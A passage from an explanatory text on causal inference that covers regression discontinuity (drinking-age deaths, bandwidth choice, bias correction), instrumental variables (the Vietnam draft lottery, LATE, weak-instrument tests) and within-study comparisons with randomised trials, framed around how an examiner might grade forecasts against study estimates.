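The jump at 21 measures the effect of the drinking age only if nothing else that affects deaths changes on that birthday. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use*, a study of drivers who died in crashes, raises the possibility that young people leave education or start full-time work around then. Those changes happen on different dates for different people, so their effects should appear gradually around age 21 rather than as a jump.

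Other laws that change at 21 are a more serious rival explanation. In the years of the study, federal law also barred licensed dealers from selling handguns to anyone under 21, so easier access to handguns could explain part of the rise in suicides. The near-zero estimate for homicide is only weak evidence against this, because it groups deaths by the victim's age rather than the killer's. Comparing gun suicides with other suicides would be a better test. Access to handguns is hardly a plausible explanation for the result on motor accidents.

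Researchers can check continuity more directly than they can check the assumptions behind the other two designs. Anything the policy cannot affect should not jump at the cutoff. Angrist and Pischke report that deaths from cancer and other internal causes barely change at 21, and that deaths spike after the 21st birthday but not after the 20th or 22nd. With difference-in-differences, similar checks cover only the years before the policy, but the assumption is about the years after it. With an instrumental variable, no data can directly show that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. Still, as with checks of earlier trends, researchers with a small sample may miss a jump large enough to matter.

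### How wide a window to use

Few people are exactly at a cutoff, so researchers use people within some distance of it and fit a line or curve to each side. Economists call that distance the bandwidth. A wider bandwidth includes more people but makes it easier to mistake a bend in the data for a jump at the cutoff.

Suppose a policy has no effect and the outcome follows a smooth curve, 50 + 12x² below the cutoff and 50 − 12x² above it, where x is the distance from the cutoff in years. A researcher fits a straight line to each side. Because straight lines can't match the curve's bend, they reach the cutoff at different heights. The table assumes that people are spread evenly by age and that a one-year window gives a standard error of 1.

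| Window on each side | False jump | Standard error | Typical total error | 95% intervals that contain the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 1 | 4.1 | 2% |
| 6 months | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 89% |
| 3 months | 0.25 | 2 | 2.0 | 95% |

Halving the window cuts the bias to a quarter and multiplies the standard error by about 1.4. In general, for a bandwidth h and a sample of n people,

mean squared error ≈ B²h⁴ + V/(nh)

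where B depends on how the curves bend at the cutoff and V on how noisy the outcomes are and how many people are near it. Researchers usually let software choose the h that minimises this sum. The best window shrinks slowly as data accumulate, since a sample has to be 32 times larger before it is worth halving h.

The window that gives the best estimate does not give a valid confidence interval. At the minimum, the bias is half the standard error, so a supposed 95% interval contains the true effect about 92% of the time. If the software picks a window twice as wide, that falls to 19%. Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik (2014), in *Robust Nonparametric Confidence Intervals for Regression-Discontinuity Designs*, warned that this problem potentially affects many published applications, and proposed a correction in three steps:

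1. Estimate how much the outcome curves on each side of the cutoff.
2. Subtract the bias that this curvature implies.
3. Widen the interval, because the estimate of the bias is itself uncertain.

When all the steps use the same window, they give the same result as fitting a quadratic curve instead of a straight line. For the six-month window in the example, this removes the false jump and raises the standard error from 1.4 to 2.1.

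The software manual by Calonico, Cattaneo and colleagues describes output that pairs the uncorrected estimate with the corrected interval, so the estimate need not lie in the middle of that interval. An examiner who scores forecasts against a study that reports results this way should take the estimate and its standard error from the same method.

Some researchers have instead kept all the data and fitted a cubic or more flexible curve. Gelman and Imbens (2019), in *Why High-Order Polynomials Should Not Be Used in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, found that this gives noisy estimates, results that change with the degree of the polynomial, and confidence intervals that miss the true effect too often. A World Bank blog post on their argument explains that such a curve can give huge weight to people far from the cutoff. In the drinking example, the death rate of 19-year-olds could then strongly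 influence the estimated jump at 21. Gelman and Imbens favour straight lines or quadratics close to the cutoff, but Gelman and Imbens (2025) accept newer evidence that these can also produce false positives.

The choice can change an answer key. The lecture slides include estimates from David Card, Carlos Dobkin and Nicole Maestas of what happens to emergency patients in California when they reach 65 and qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. With a quadratic, the share who die within a year falls by 1.0 percentage point (standard error 0.4). With a cubic and some extra controls, it falls by 0.4 points (0.5), and with local straight lines by 0.8 (0.3). A test of direction would label the effect "decrease" with the quadratic or the straight lines, but "none" with the cubic. The drinking-age estimate is less sensitive to the choice. Allowing a curve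 on each side of 21 raises it from 7.7 to 9.5 deaths per 100,000, and Angrist and Pischke report that it changes little over a wide range of windows.

### When the cutoff changes only the chance of treatment

Sometimes crossing the cutoff makes treatment more likely without settling it. Economists call this a fuzzy design, and divide one jump by another:

effect of treatment = jump in the outcome / jump in the share treated

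If reaching a pass mark raises enrolment in a programme from 20% to 70% and average earnings by $500, the estimated effect of enrolling is $500 / 0.5, or $1,000. This is a local average treatment effect, which applies to people at the cutoff who enrol because they passed.

The same division works when the amount of treatment changes at the cutoff. Boston Latin School admits pupils by examination, and those who just qualify have classmates whose earlier maths scores are 0.80 SD higher than those of the classmates of pupils who just miss. The difference in the pupils' own later maths scores is −0.02 SD. Angrist and Pischke therefore estimate that a 1 SD increase in classmates' earlier scores changes a pupil's score by about −0.02 SD, whereas an ordinary regression gives an estimate of +0.25 SD. The division assumes that admission affects scores only through classmates. If admission also brings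 better teachers, as it may, the estimate includes their effect too.

Carpenter and Dobkin divided the 9% rise in deaths by the 21% rise in drinking days and concluded that 1% more drinking days means about 0.4% more deaths. This assumes that drinking affects deaths only through the number of days on which people drink. The assumption fails if some people start drinking much more heavily without drinking on more days, so the 9% is a safer reference answer than the 0.4%.

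### Which forecasts the estimate can mark

Regression discontinuity rests on a more credible assumption, but its estimates are less precise. It uses only people near the cutoff, and estimating the height of a line at its end is less precise than averaging the points along it. If people are spread evenly over the window, the variance is four times that of a simple comparison of averages, so the design needs about four times as many people in the window as a randomised trial would. Carpenter and Dobkin had death records for the whole United States, but the Boston estimate of −0.02 SD has a standard error of 0.10, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.18 SD. That estimate can't rule out a forecast of either a 0.1 SD gain or a 0.1 SD loss.

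The other limitation is that the estimate applies only at the cutoff. A forecast might be that lowering the drinking age from 21 to 20 would cause 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 people aged 20. That is close to what the study measured. Roughly four million Americans are that age, so the two estimates of the jump imply about 300 to 380 extra deaths a year. An examiner could reasonably mark down a forecast of no change, or of 2,000 extra deaths.

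The effect of raising the drinking age from 21 to 22 depends on how long the jump in deaths at 21 lasts. On and just after the 21st birthday, daily deaths exceed the usual 150 or so in the data by about 100. A higher limit would mostly postpone deaths from birthday parties by a year, but those deaths do not explain the whole jump. Even two such days would add only 200 deaths to a yearly total of about 55,000, or less than 0.4%. They would raise deaths in the first week by 19%, however, so a study with a one-week window would mostly measure the effect of the party. Angrist and Pischke extend their fitted curves to age 23 and still find about 5 extra deaths per 100,000. That figure relies on a guess about how 23-year-olds would fare if they could not drink legally, because the data include no 23-year-olds in that position.

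Lowering the limit to 18 would affect people further from the cutoff and could also make alcohol easier for younger pupils to get in high schools, so an examiner would need other evidence. Carpenter and Dobkin (2011), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health*, also looked at states that changed their limits in the 1970s and 1980s. Both those changes and the jump at 21 point to about 8 more deaths per 100,000 person-years among people aged 18 to 20, according to the summary in Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011). Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman, in *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control*, found that Canada's limits, which are 18 or 19 depending on the province, reduce deaths among young men but have much smaller effects on women. Miron and Tetelbaum (2009), in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives*, disagree about the American state laws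 and argue that any reduction in traffic deaths soon faded. The evidence favours a forecast of more deaths, but it is too indirect to show whether a forecast of 5 per 100,000 is better than one of 10.

Researchers can't use the estimate to judge a forecast about abolishing the limit. Everyone just below the cutoff was almost 21 and lived in a country where shops and bars had to refuse to sell them alcohol. Without a limit, 14-year-olds could buy alcohol, and shops, parents and schools would respond. The jump at 21 contains no information about those responses, however precisely researchers measure it.

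## Instrumental variables

The division used in a fuzzy regression discontinuity also works without a cutoff if researchers have an instrumental variable, or instrument. Some instruments are lotteries, while others are natural or historical factors that researchers argue are nearly as random as a lottery.

### The Vietnam draft lottery

In the early 1970s the US government used a lottery to decide which young men it could draft. The lottery gave every date of birth a number from 1 to 365, and the military called men in numerical order up to a ceiling. For men born in 1950 the ceiling was 195, so those with that number or a lower one were "draft-eligible". Angrist's *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery* used eligibility as an instrument to estimate how military service affected earnings about ten years later. Simply comparing veterans with other men would have been misleading,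 because men with poor civilian prospects were probably more likely to enlist and the military turned away men who failed its medical and aptitude tests.

Among white men born in 1950, 35.3% of those who were eligible served, compared with 19.3% of the others. In 1981 the eligible men earned $488 less on average. The estimated effect of service is one difference divided by the other:

effect of service = −$488 / 0.159 ≈ −$3,070 a year

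Eligibility changed whether a man served in only about 16 cases out of 100, so dividing the effect of eligibility on earnings by that share gives the effect of service. Per 100 eligible men, the total loss was about $48,800. If it fell entirely on the 16 men whose service depended on eligibility, each lost about $3,070. Angrist converted this to 1978 dollars, which gives the published figure of −$2,196, with a standard error of $1,070. Across birth years, Angrist put the loss at roughly 15% of annual earnings in the early 1980s.

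The estimate depends on the denominator, the effect of draft eligibility on military service, as much as on the earnings data. Angrist had to take the share who served from a small survey. Angrist, Chen and Song, in *Long-term Consequences of Vietnam-Era Conscription*, later had two better sources for white men born from 1950 to 1952. Eligibility raised service by 18.4 percentage points in Social Security records and by 14.0 points in the census. If eligible men earned 2% less, the estimated loss from serving would be 11% of earnings using the Social Security figure and 14% using the census figure.

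### The four assumptions

The instrument must change who gets treated, which economists call relevance. Researchers can test this by estimating the denominator, known as the first stage. For nonwhite men born in 1950, eligibility raised service by an estimated 6.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5, so it may have had no effect. Eligible men in this group earned $535 more in 1981 than the others. Dividing that by 0.060 would suggest that service raised earnings by $8,900 a year, but that result is noise divided by a number close to zero. Angrist calculated such ratios only for white men.

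Independence means that the instrument is unrelated to anything else that affects treatment or the outcome, as if assigned at random. A lottery achieves this by design. The first draft lottery, in December 1969, was badly mixed and gave men born late in the year too many low numbers, but researchers can adjust for month of birth, as Angrist and colleagues later did. Researchers can also check whether the groups had similar outcomes before the lottery could affect them. In 1969, eligible white men born in 1950 earned $2 less than ineligible ones, with a standard error of $35, and by 1971 they earned $326 less.

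Without a lottery, such checks cover only what researchers have measured. One study of heart attacks used the distance from a patient's home to a specialist hospital as an instrument for intensive treatment. People in the countryside live further from such hospitals and differ from city dwellers in other ways. The study therefore adjusted for the distance to the nearest hospital of any kind, but nobody can be sure that this removed all the relevant differences.

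The exclusion restriction requires the instrument to affect the outcome only through the treatment. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) calls it the most critical and typically the most controversial assumption. Even a perfect lottery does not guarantee that it holds. Random draft numbers ensured that eligible and ineligible men had similar backgrounds, but a man with a low number might have stayed in college or left the country to avoid the draft, and either could have changed his later earnings. By one estimate, the draft raised college enrolment 6–7% above its normal level. Angrist found no sign that lottery numbers were related to anything except service, and argued that extra schooling would have raised the earnings of eligible men, so the true loss from service would be larger than the estimate.

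This problem often arises among people whose treatment the instrument does not change. Jones's *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* uses simple examples to show that exclusion is likely to fail for them in some common situations. In the draft lottery, these people include men who would have avoided service whatever their number but had to go to more trouble if it was low.

Monotonicity requires the instrument to push everyone whose treatment it changes in the same direction. In the draft study, this rules out men who would have served if ineligible but stayed out if eligible. That is plausible because eligibility made it harder to stay out. The assumption is less plausible in studies that compare defendants randomly assigned to strict and lenient judges. A judge who is stricter overall may be more lenient with drug offenders, some of whom would then go to prison only if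 assigned to the judge who is more lenient overall.

Data can sometimes contradict exclusion and monotonicity but can't confirm them. Imbens gives an example from an experiment in which randomly chosen doctors received a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients against flu. If the letter put nobody off vaccination and affected hospitalisation only through vaccination, the vaccinated patients in the letter group include everyone who would have been vaccinated anyway, plus some others. The share of patients who were both vaccinated and hospitalised should then be at least as high with the letter as without it. It was slightly lower, at 2.11% with the letter (31 of 1,472 patients) and 2.16% without it (30 of 1,389), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

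### Whose effect the ratio measures

If service affected every man equally, the ratio would estimate that common effect. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, worked out what it estimates when effects differ. With the draft lottery, monotonicity leaves three kinds of men:

| | Serves if ineligible | Serves if eligible | Share of white men born in 1950 |
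|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | yes | yes | 19.3% |
| Compliers | no | yes | 15.9% |
| Never-takers | no | no | 64.7% |

Eligibility does not change whether always-takers or never-takers serve. By the exclusion restriction, it therefore does not change their earnings either, so they contribute nothing to the difference between eligible and ineligible men:

effect of eligibility on earnings = share of compliers × average effect of service on compliers

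The effect of eligibility on service equals the share of compliers. Dividing the effect of eligibility on the outcome by this share gives the average effect of service on compliers, which Imbens and Angrist called the local average treatment effect (LATE).

Monotonicity matters because the estimate gives negative weight to "defiers", people who do the opposite of what the instrument encourages. Suppose 20% of people are compliers who would gain $1,000 from a treatment, and 5% are defiers who would gain $5,000. The numerator is 0.20 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $5,000 = −$50, and the denominator is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The estimated effect is −$333, even though the treatment benefits everyone who receives it. The distortion is small when there are few defiers or when the effects on compliers and defiers hardly differ.

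Compliers may be a small part of the group a forecast is about. In the Social Security data, 38% of white men born from 1950 to 1952 were eligible, eligibility raised the share who served by 18 percentage points, and 27% of all the men served. So about a quarter of the veterans (0.38 × 0.18 / 0.27) served because of the lottery. Most of the rest were volunteers, and Angrist thought their careers probably suffered less. If service cost compliers 15% of their earnings and cost the other veterans nothing, the average loss among all veterans would be about 4%. A forecast of 4% would then be correct but look far too optimistic beside the lottery estimate of 15%.

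The data may reveal little about the effect on people other than compliers. In the flu experiment, the estimated effect of vaccination on compliers was a fall of 12.5 percentage points in flu-related hospitalisation, with a standard error of 9.0. Under the same assumptions, the average effect on all patients could be anything from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 64, even before accounting for sampling error. The range is this wide because the data contain no vaccinated never-takers and no unvaccinated always-takers, so it has to allow for every possible outcome in those cases.

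### How a small direct effect becomes a large bias

Suppose the instrument also has a direct effect on the outcome, averaging γ per person. If π is the effect of the instrument on the share treated, then, sampling error aside,

estimate = effect on compliers + γ/π

The instrumental variables estimate divides any direct effect of the instrument on the outcome by π, so a smaller π produces a larger bias. Suppose draft eligibility raised earnings by $100 a year through extra schooling. Eligibility raised the probability of service by 15.9 percentage points (π = 0.159), so the $100 would add about $630 to the estimate, and the true effect of service would be about −$3,700 instead of the estimated −$3,070. If eligibility had raised the probability by only 5 points, the same $100 would have added $2,000.

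A larger sample does not reduce the bias from an instrument's direct effect on the outcome. The Social Security records give a first stage ten times as precise as Angrist's original survey did, but the resulting estimate still includes any direct effect multiplied by more than five.

Weather is a popular instrument because nobody controls it. Imbens describes Kathryn Graddy's study of the Fulton fish market in New York, which used storms at sea to estimate how buyers respond to price. Storms made fish harder to catch, and on stormy days the logarithm of the price was 0.34 higher and the logarithm of the quantity sold was 0.36 lower, so a 1% rise in price appeared to reduce purchases by about 1.1%. This estimate depends on the assumption that storms at sea do not change how much fish people want at a given price. The assumption fails if a storm also keeps diners at home, although researchers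 can adjust for the weather on land.

The political scientist Jonathan Mellon reviewed 289 studies to show how widespread this problem could be, and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to the weather. In any study that uses weather as an instrument, each of these variables is a possible way for the weather to affect the outcome other than through the treatment. For example, if rain keeps voters at home and also affects incomes, researchers who use rain to isolate the effect of turnout have to explain why incomes don't matter for their outcome. Mellon also used sensitivity analysis to show that many of these violations could be large enough to overturn published results.

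The 194 variables are potential violations of the exclusion restriction, and most will be irrelevant to any given study. Few, for example, have much to do with one day's demand for fish. But given the catalogue, a careful researcher can no longer just say that weather is random, because randomness supports independence but not exclusion.

### How strong the first stage must be

A first stage that is small relative to its standard error causes a separate problem, even if exclusion holds perfectly. The denominator may then be close to zero by chance, and the estimate tends to drift towards the confounded comparison that the instrument was meant to replace. Economists measure strength with the first-stage F-statistic. With one instrument,

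F = (first stage / its standard error)²

For white men born in 1950, F is (0.159/0.040)², or about 16. Following work by Douglas Staiger and James Stock in the 1990s, many economists trust the usual confidence interval if F is above 10.

Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020) showed in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* that F has to exceed 104.7, rather than 10, to keep false positives at 5% in the worst case. If researchers keep the threshold at 10, an estimate has to be at least 3.43 times its standard error to count as significant, instead of the usual 1.96. They also proposed a less drastic method, called tF, which widens the confidence interval by an amount that depends on F. In their revised version (2021), they examined 61 papers from the *American Economic Review*. Among estimates that were significant by the usual standard and had an F above 10, about a quarter were no longer significant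 under tF.

Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, replied that the worst case hardly ever occurs, because it requires the unobserved influences on treatment to be almost perfectly correlated with the unobserved influences on the outcome. If that correlation is below about 0.76, a 95% interval contains the true effect at least 90% of the time, however weak the instrument. This is because a weaker instrument increases the standard error as well as the bias, so the interval widens as the estimate gets worse. In three well-known studies they re-examined, the correlation was never above 0.47.

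They also found that discarding studies with a low F usually makes the bias worse. A weak instrument is most likely to pass the test when it is correlated, by chance, with the influences it should be unrelated to. Tests of earlier trends in difference-in-differences can make the bias worse in the same way.

Another method, which Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin published in 1949, works whether the instrument is strong or weak. It never divides by the first stage. It keeps every value β for which the earnings gap minus β times the gap in service is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. Applied to the earnings of white men born in 1950, the methods give different ranges:

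| Method | 95% interval for the effect in 1981 (1978 dollars) | Label in a test of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard error, which treats the first stage as exact | −4,300 to −100 | decrease |
| Usual formula, allowing for error in the first stage | −4,600 to +200 | none |
| tF | −5,500 to +1,200 | none |
| Anderson–Rubin | −5,700 to −100 | decrease |

Angrist and Kolesár have the stronger argument about typical studies, but an examiner does not need to settle the dispute, because the Anderson–Rubin interval is valid in either case. When used to test whether the effect is zero, the interval gives the same result as a plain test of the earnings gap. That gap was 2.05 standard errors, so "decrease" is the right label, but only narrowly. Angrist's combined estimate for four birth years, −$1,920 with a standard error of $576, is a better basis for a reference answer.

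### Whether a complier effect answers a policy question

The local average treatment effect (LATE) is a policy's average effect on compliers, the people whose treatment the instrument happened to change. A government rarely wants to know the effect on that group. The economist Angus Deaton wrote, in a passage Imbens quotes, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE". Deaton objected that researchers should choose the question first. When they use an instrument, it determines whose effect they estimate, and they may then present the result as the one they had wanted all along. Nobody can list the compliers, because that would require knowing what each person would have done with a different lottery number.

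James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil made the objection constructive by defining the quantity a government would need. Their policy-relevant treatment effect compares outcomes under a proposed policy with outcomes under the current one, per additional person treated:

(average outcome under new policy − average outcome under current policy) / (share treated under new policy − share treated under current policy)

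This has the same form as the lottery ratio, but the people who change their behaviour may be different. Suppose the army raises pay to expand. A fifth of the new recruits resemble the men whom the lottery pushed into service and would lose $3,000 a year in later earnings, while the rest would gain $500 a year. The policy-relevant effect is 0.2 × (−$3,000) + 0.8 × $500, or −$200 a year. The lottery estimate would be badly wrong for this policy, even if it were exactly right for compliers. It would be a much better guide to the effect of a new draft with similar exemptions.

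Heckman and Vytlacil showed that an instrumental variables estimate and the effect of a new policy are both averages of the same underlying effects, with different weights on people who are more or less reluctant to take the treatment. If an instrument reaches people at many levels of reluctance, researchers can estimate those effects separately and reweight them for the new policy. A single lottery with two outcomes does not provide enough information. Mogstad, Santos and Torgovitsky, in *Using Instrumental Variables for Inference About Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters*, propose a method for drawing conclusions about people whom the instrument did not affect, but it needs further assumptions about how their effects relate to those of compliers.

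Guido Imbens answered Deaton in a 2010 article, "Better LATE than nothing", and returned to the argument in 2014 with an analogy. If a medical trial included only men, he argued, researchers should report the result for men and admit that it may not hold for women, rather than discard it. He conceded that instruments are slightly worse, because researchers cannot identify which individuals the estimate applies to.

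Imbens is right that the complier effect is worth reporting, but as Deaton and Heckman rightly argue, it is often not the effect a government is asking about. This conflict is less serious for an examiner, who can write the question to fit the study. An examiner who instead asks about a policy's effect in general, then marks the answers against the effect on compliers, can penalise the better forecaster.

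### Which instruments can mark a forecast

With a lottery, the safest question is about the effect of the lottery itself, such as "How much less will draft-eligible white men born in 1950 earn in 1981 than ineligible ones?" The reference answer is $488, with a standard error of $238. It depends only on the draw being random, not on assumptions about exclusion, monotonicity or compliers. This kind of question is also more useful for many social programmes, because governments can usually offer a programme but can't make people take it up.

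An examiner who wants the effect of the treatment can use the ratio if the lottery is unlikely to have changed people's lives in other ways. The question should then describe the compliers as clearly as possible ("men who served because of the draft") and specify the period. Angrist and colleagues estimated that service lowered white veterans' earnings by about 16.5% in the 1970s and 10.5% in the 1980s, and found no significant loss after 1990. A forecast of a lasting 15% loss would therefore have looked very accurate in 1984 but wrong ten years later. In his original study, Angrist had extrapolated that the loss would disappear at about age 50, with a standard error of 16 years, but it disappeared at about 40.

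When the case for an instrument rests on a story, an examiner should also ask how large a direct effect on the outcome would have to be to account for the whole result, since any such effect enters the numerator of the estimate. In the fish market, storms would have to reduce the amount people wanted to buy at a given price by about 30%. That seems unlikely for weather at sea, so an examiner can use the study to judge whether a forecast got the direction right. But a reduction half as large would account for half the estimated response to price, so the study is a poor basis for choosing between forecasts of −0.6% and −1.1%.

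The seniority instrument in Feyrer and Sacerdote's study of the stimulus is harder to defend in this way. Senior members of Congress may win their states other federal money, which could create jobs whether or not the stimulus did. An examiner would need evidence on how much other money seniority brings before using the estimate to grade even a forecast of the effect's direction. Without that evidence, the estimate can still inform a discussion of the policy, but it should not decide a forecaster's score.

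## Comparisons of the three designs with randomised trials

Nobody can observe whether parallel trends, continuity or exclusion held. If a programme has had a randomised trial, though, researchers can judge a design by using it to estimate the programme's effect without the random assignment, then comparing that estimate with the trial's. This is called a within-study comparison.

### LaLonde's test of job-training estimates

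The economist Robert LaLonde made the method famous in 1986, and Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, review his study and reanalyse its data. LaLonde used the National Supported Work demonstration, an American programme that gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of supervised training and then helped them look for work. The men were former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts, and the women were on welfare. A lottery decided who got a place. LaLonde's test had four steps:

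1. Take the trial's own estimate as the benchmark. Training raised earnings in 1978 by about $886 for men and $851 for women.
2. Set aside the trial's control group and replace it with a comparison group of people from two national surveys.
3. Estimate the effect again using the methods economists relied on at the time, including two versions of difference-in-differences.
4. Subtract the benchmark from each new estimate.

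Both estimates use the same treated group, so its average outcome cancels out:

(treated − comparison) − (treated − control) = control − comparison

The test therefore shows whether the comparison group, after any adjustments, has the same average outcome as the control group and so gives the right average for Y(0), the potential outcome without treatment.

In LaLonde's data, estimates that used survey comparison groups usually did not match the trial's result. The men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while the men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. Many of the survey-based estimates were large and negative, with modest standard errors, so a researcher without the trial might have concluded with some confidence that training did harm. The estimates also varied widely between methods, and tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to help choose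 between them.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same trial. They kept the 185 of the 297 treated men whose 1974 earnings were also available, and compared them only with survey members who had similar characteristics. Their estimates came close to the trial's estimate for this subgroup, $1,794. That was about twice LaLonde's figure for men, so the benchmark itself depended heavily on which participants it covered.

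Imbens and Xu found that modern methods largely agree with one another on these data once the comparison group contains only people similar to the trainees. They then applied the methods to earnings in 1975, before the training began, when the true effect had to be zero. The methods generally failed this placebo test by finding an effect, so where they matched the trial, they may have done so partly by luck.

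### What makes a comparison fair

A gap between the randomised and non-randomised estimates measures bias only if both studies have the same treated group, outcome and estimand. In LaLonde's comparison, the outcomes did not quite match because the surveys and the trial measured earnings somewhat differently. The survey respondents also lived in different places from the trial participants. Some of the gap may therefore have come from these differences in the data rather than from the lack of random assignment.

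Differences in the estimand are easier to overlook. *Can Non-Randomised Studies of Interventions Provide Unbiased Effect Estimates* (Waddington, Villar and Valentine, 2022) cites a cash-transfer programme in Ecuador that raised school enrolment among the poorest fifth of families but not among the next fifth. A regression discontinuity estimate at the boundary between those groups could differ from the trial's overall average even if both were correct. When Waddington and colleagues compared regression discontinuity estimates with trial results for people near the cutoff, the average absolute gap was 0.05 SD, compared with 0.09 SD when they used the trial's average for everybody.

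Researchers who already know the trial's result might also choose the analysis that comes closest to it, perhaps unintentionally. Waddington and colleagues describe one team that covered the results sections of the original articles with Post-it notes until it had finished its own analysis. Most teams don't take this kind of precaution, though a plot of the gaps in the development studies showed no sign of selective reporting.

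Comparing a design's estimate with a trial's also requires a decision about how much bias is acceptable. Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, treat a bias of up to 0.10 standard deviations (SD) as equivalent to none. In education, 0.10 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile. One review of 76 meta-analyses, cited by Waddington and colleagues, put the average effect of education programmes at 0.2 to 0.3 SD, so a bias within the margin could be a third or a half of the effect. For the men in LaLonde's trial, whose 1975 earnings had an SD of about $5,000, the margin would be about $500, compared with a total effect of $886.

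The trial has sampling error too. With LaLonde's group sizes, that same standard deviation implies a standard error of about $380, which puts the 95% interval for the men's benchmark at roughly $140 to $1,630. If two trials of the same programme each have a standard error of 0.10 SD, their estimates will differ by more than 0.10 SD about half the time. An unbiased design with the same standard error would fail the 0.10 SD test just as often. A significance test would also miss a bias of 0.2 SD about 70% of the time with these standard errors. Researchers pool within-study comparisons because a single one provides little information unless both studies are large.

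### Regression discontinuity estimates and their benchmarks

*The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Chaplin, Cook and colleagues, 2018) pooled 15 comparisons in which a trial and a regression discontinuity estimated the effect at the same cutoff. The two estimates differed by less than 0.01 SD on average. After a statistical adjustment called shrinkage, none of the 15 differences exceeded 0.07 SD.

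Shrinkage pulls each study's result towards the others, and pulls harder on small studies, because a large gap in a small study is probably mostly chance. Suppose the biases of different studies have a standard deviation of 0.05 SD around zero, and one study shows a gap of 0.20 SD with a standard error of 0.10. The best guess at that study's bias is

0.20 × 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.04 SD

The 0.07 figure therefore estimates the design's bias in these studies. A single published estimate can be off by more than that because it also has sampling error. Without shrinkage, the average gap was still close to zero, but the individual gaps were more spread out, especially in small samples and in studies that assumed a particular shape for the curve on each side of the cutoff. In an interview about the paper, Chaplin and colleagues recommend the unshrunken results for judging a single new study,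 and advise particular caution below about 1,100 observations. They also explain that many of the 15 studies did not report enough to calculate a standard error for the gap. Chaplin and colleagues used sample sizes as a rough substitute, so the division between bias and sampling error is approximate.

Elections offer an unusually clean test of regression discontinuity when ties at the cutoff are broken by lottery. In Finnish municipal elections, the candidates with the most personal votes take their party's seats, and if two candidates on the same list tie for the last seat, the law requires a random draw. *When does regression discontinuity design work* (Hyytinen, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2018) used 1,351 tied candidates to test whether holding a seat helps a politician win the next election. Of those who won the draw, 32.9% were elected next time, compared with 32.5% of those who lost,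 an effect of 0.4 percentage points (95% interval −4.4 to 5.3).

They then left out the ties and compared narrow winners with narrow losers. Fitting straight lines within the windows that standard software chose gave an effect of 3.9 or 5.2 points, depending on the software's method, and both estimates were statistically significant. The data curved near the cutoff, so the straight lines produced a false jump. The bias correction described in the section on regression discontinuity reduced the estimates to 0.8 and 2.2 points, neither of them significant, but only when the researchers estimated the curvature close to the cutoff. For the second estimate, the software's default was to measure the curvature over a window four times as wide, which gave a corrected effect of 4.6 points that was still significant.

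The visible curve and the way the estimate shrank as the window narrowed are stronger evidence than the lottery that the uncorrected estimates were wrong. The lottery alone does not prove it, because its interval just includes 5.2 points and neither uncorrected estimate differed from it significantly at the 5% level. The uncorrected estimates differ from the lottery estimate by 3.5 and 4.8 points, which is only about 0.07 and 0.10 SD. They would roughly count as unbiased by the 0.10 SD margin, yet they would change the label in a test of direction from "none" to "increase".

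In *When Can We Trust Regression Discontinuity Design Estimates from Close Elections*, De Magalhães, Hangartner and colleagues (2025) added 463 tied candidates from Colombia and a second outcome, whether the candidate ran again. They tried four combinations of window and curve, each with and without the correction.

| Effect of winning a seat, in percentage points | Lottery (95% interval) | Uncorrected estimates | Corrected estimates |
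|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, runs again | 1.1 (−4.0 to 6.2) | 0.0 to 2.7 | −2.4 to −0.4 |
| Colombia, runs again | 14.1 (5.5 to 22.8) | 18.8 to 19.9 | 18.9 to 19.2 |
| Finland, elected again | 0.4 (−4.4 to 5.3) | 5.6 to 11.1 | −1.0 to 4.1 |
| Colombia, elected again | −3.0 (−9.7 to 3.7) | 3.9 to 5.2 | 3.4 to 4.2 |

In Finland, the correction removed most of the false advantage in winning the next election, though one of the four corrected estimates was still significantly above zero. It barely helped in Colombia, where all four corrected estimates were significantly positive and about seven points above the lottery's. But the Colombian lottery is small, and the gap is about 1.9 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The correction made little difference to the estimates for the decision to run again, where the data follow nearly straight lines.

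Many published papers also leave out the correction. De Magalhães and colleagues reviewed 68 regression discontinuity papers published in three leading political science journals between 2016 and 2022, and only 31% reported corrected intervals. An examiner who takes reference answers from such papers will mostly get uncorrected estimates, the kind that was wrong in Finland.

### Comparison groups and changes over time

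The comparative interrupted time series design is closely related to difference-in-differences and needs several measurements before the policy. Researchers extend each group's earlier trend past the start of the policy, then compare how far the treated and comparison groups depart from their own trends. The groups may already have been drifting apart, as long as they would have continued to do so at the same rate without the policy.

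*Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* pools 12 comparisons of this design with a benchmark, which was a randomised trial in ten cases and a regression discontinuity in two. The average bias was between −0.01 and 0.042 SD, and all but one of the individual estimates were within 0.10 SD of the benchmark. These results are encouraging for studies with a long run of earlier data. They are weaker evidence about a study like the original New Jersey survey, which had only one measurement before the minimum wage rose and so no earlier trend to extend.

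Few studies directly test the simpler design, difference-in-differences. The development studies that Waddington and colleagues reviewed included only two such estimates, both from one study of migration from Tonga. They differed from the lottery result by an average of 0.14 SD, or 21% of the effect. LaLonde's two versions of the design did badly, but he compared former prisoners and addicts with a national sample of working men, and few researchers would now expect those groups to follow parallel trends.

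Zurovac and colleagues provide broader evidence on what makes a comparison group work. They started from 95 manuscripts and kept 39 within-study comparisons, having excluded others for reasons such as an unbalanced trial or mismatched estimands. They sorted the estimates by whether the study had each of three features:

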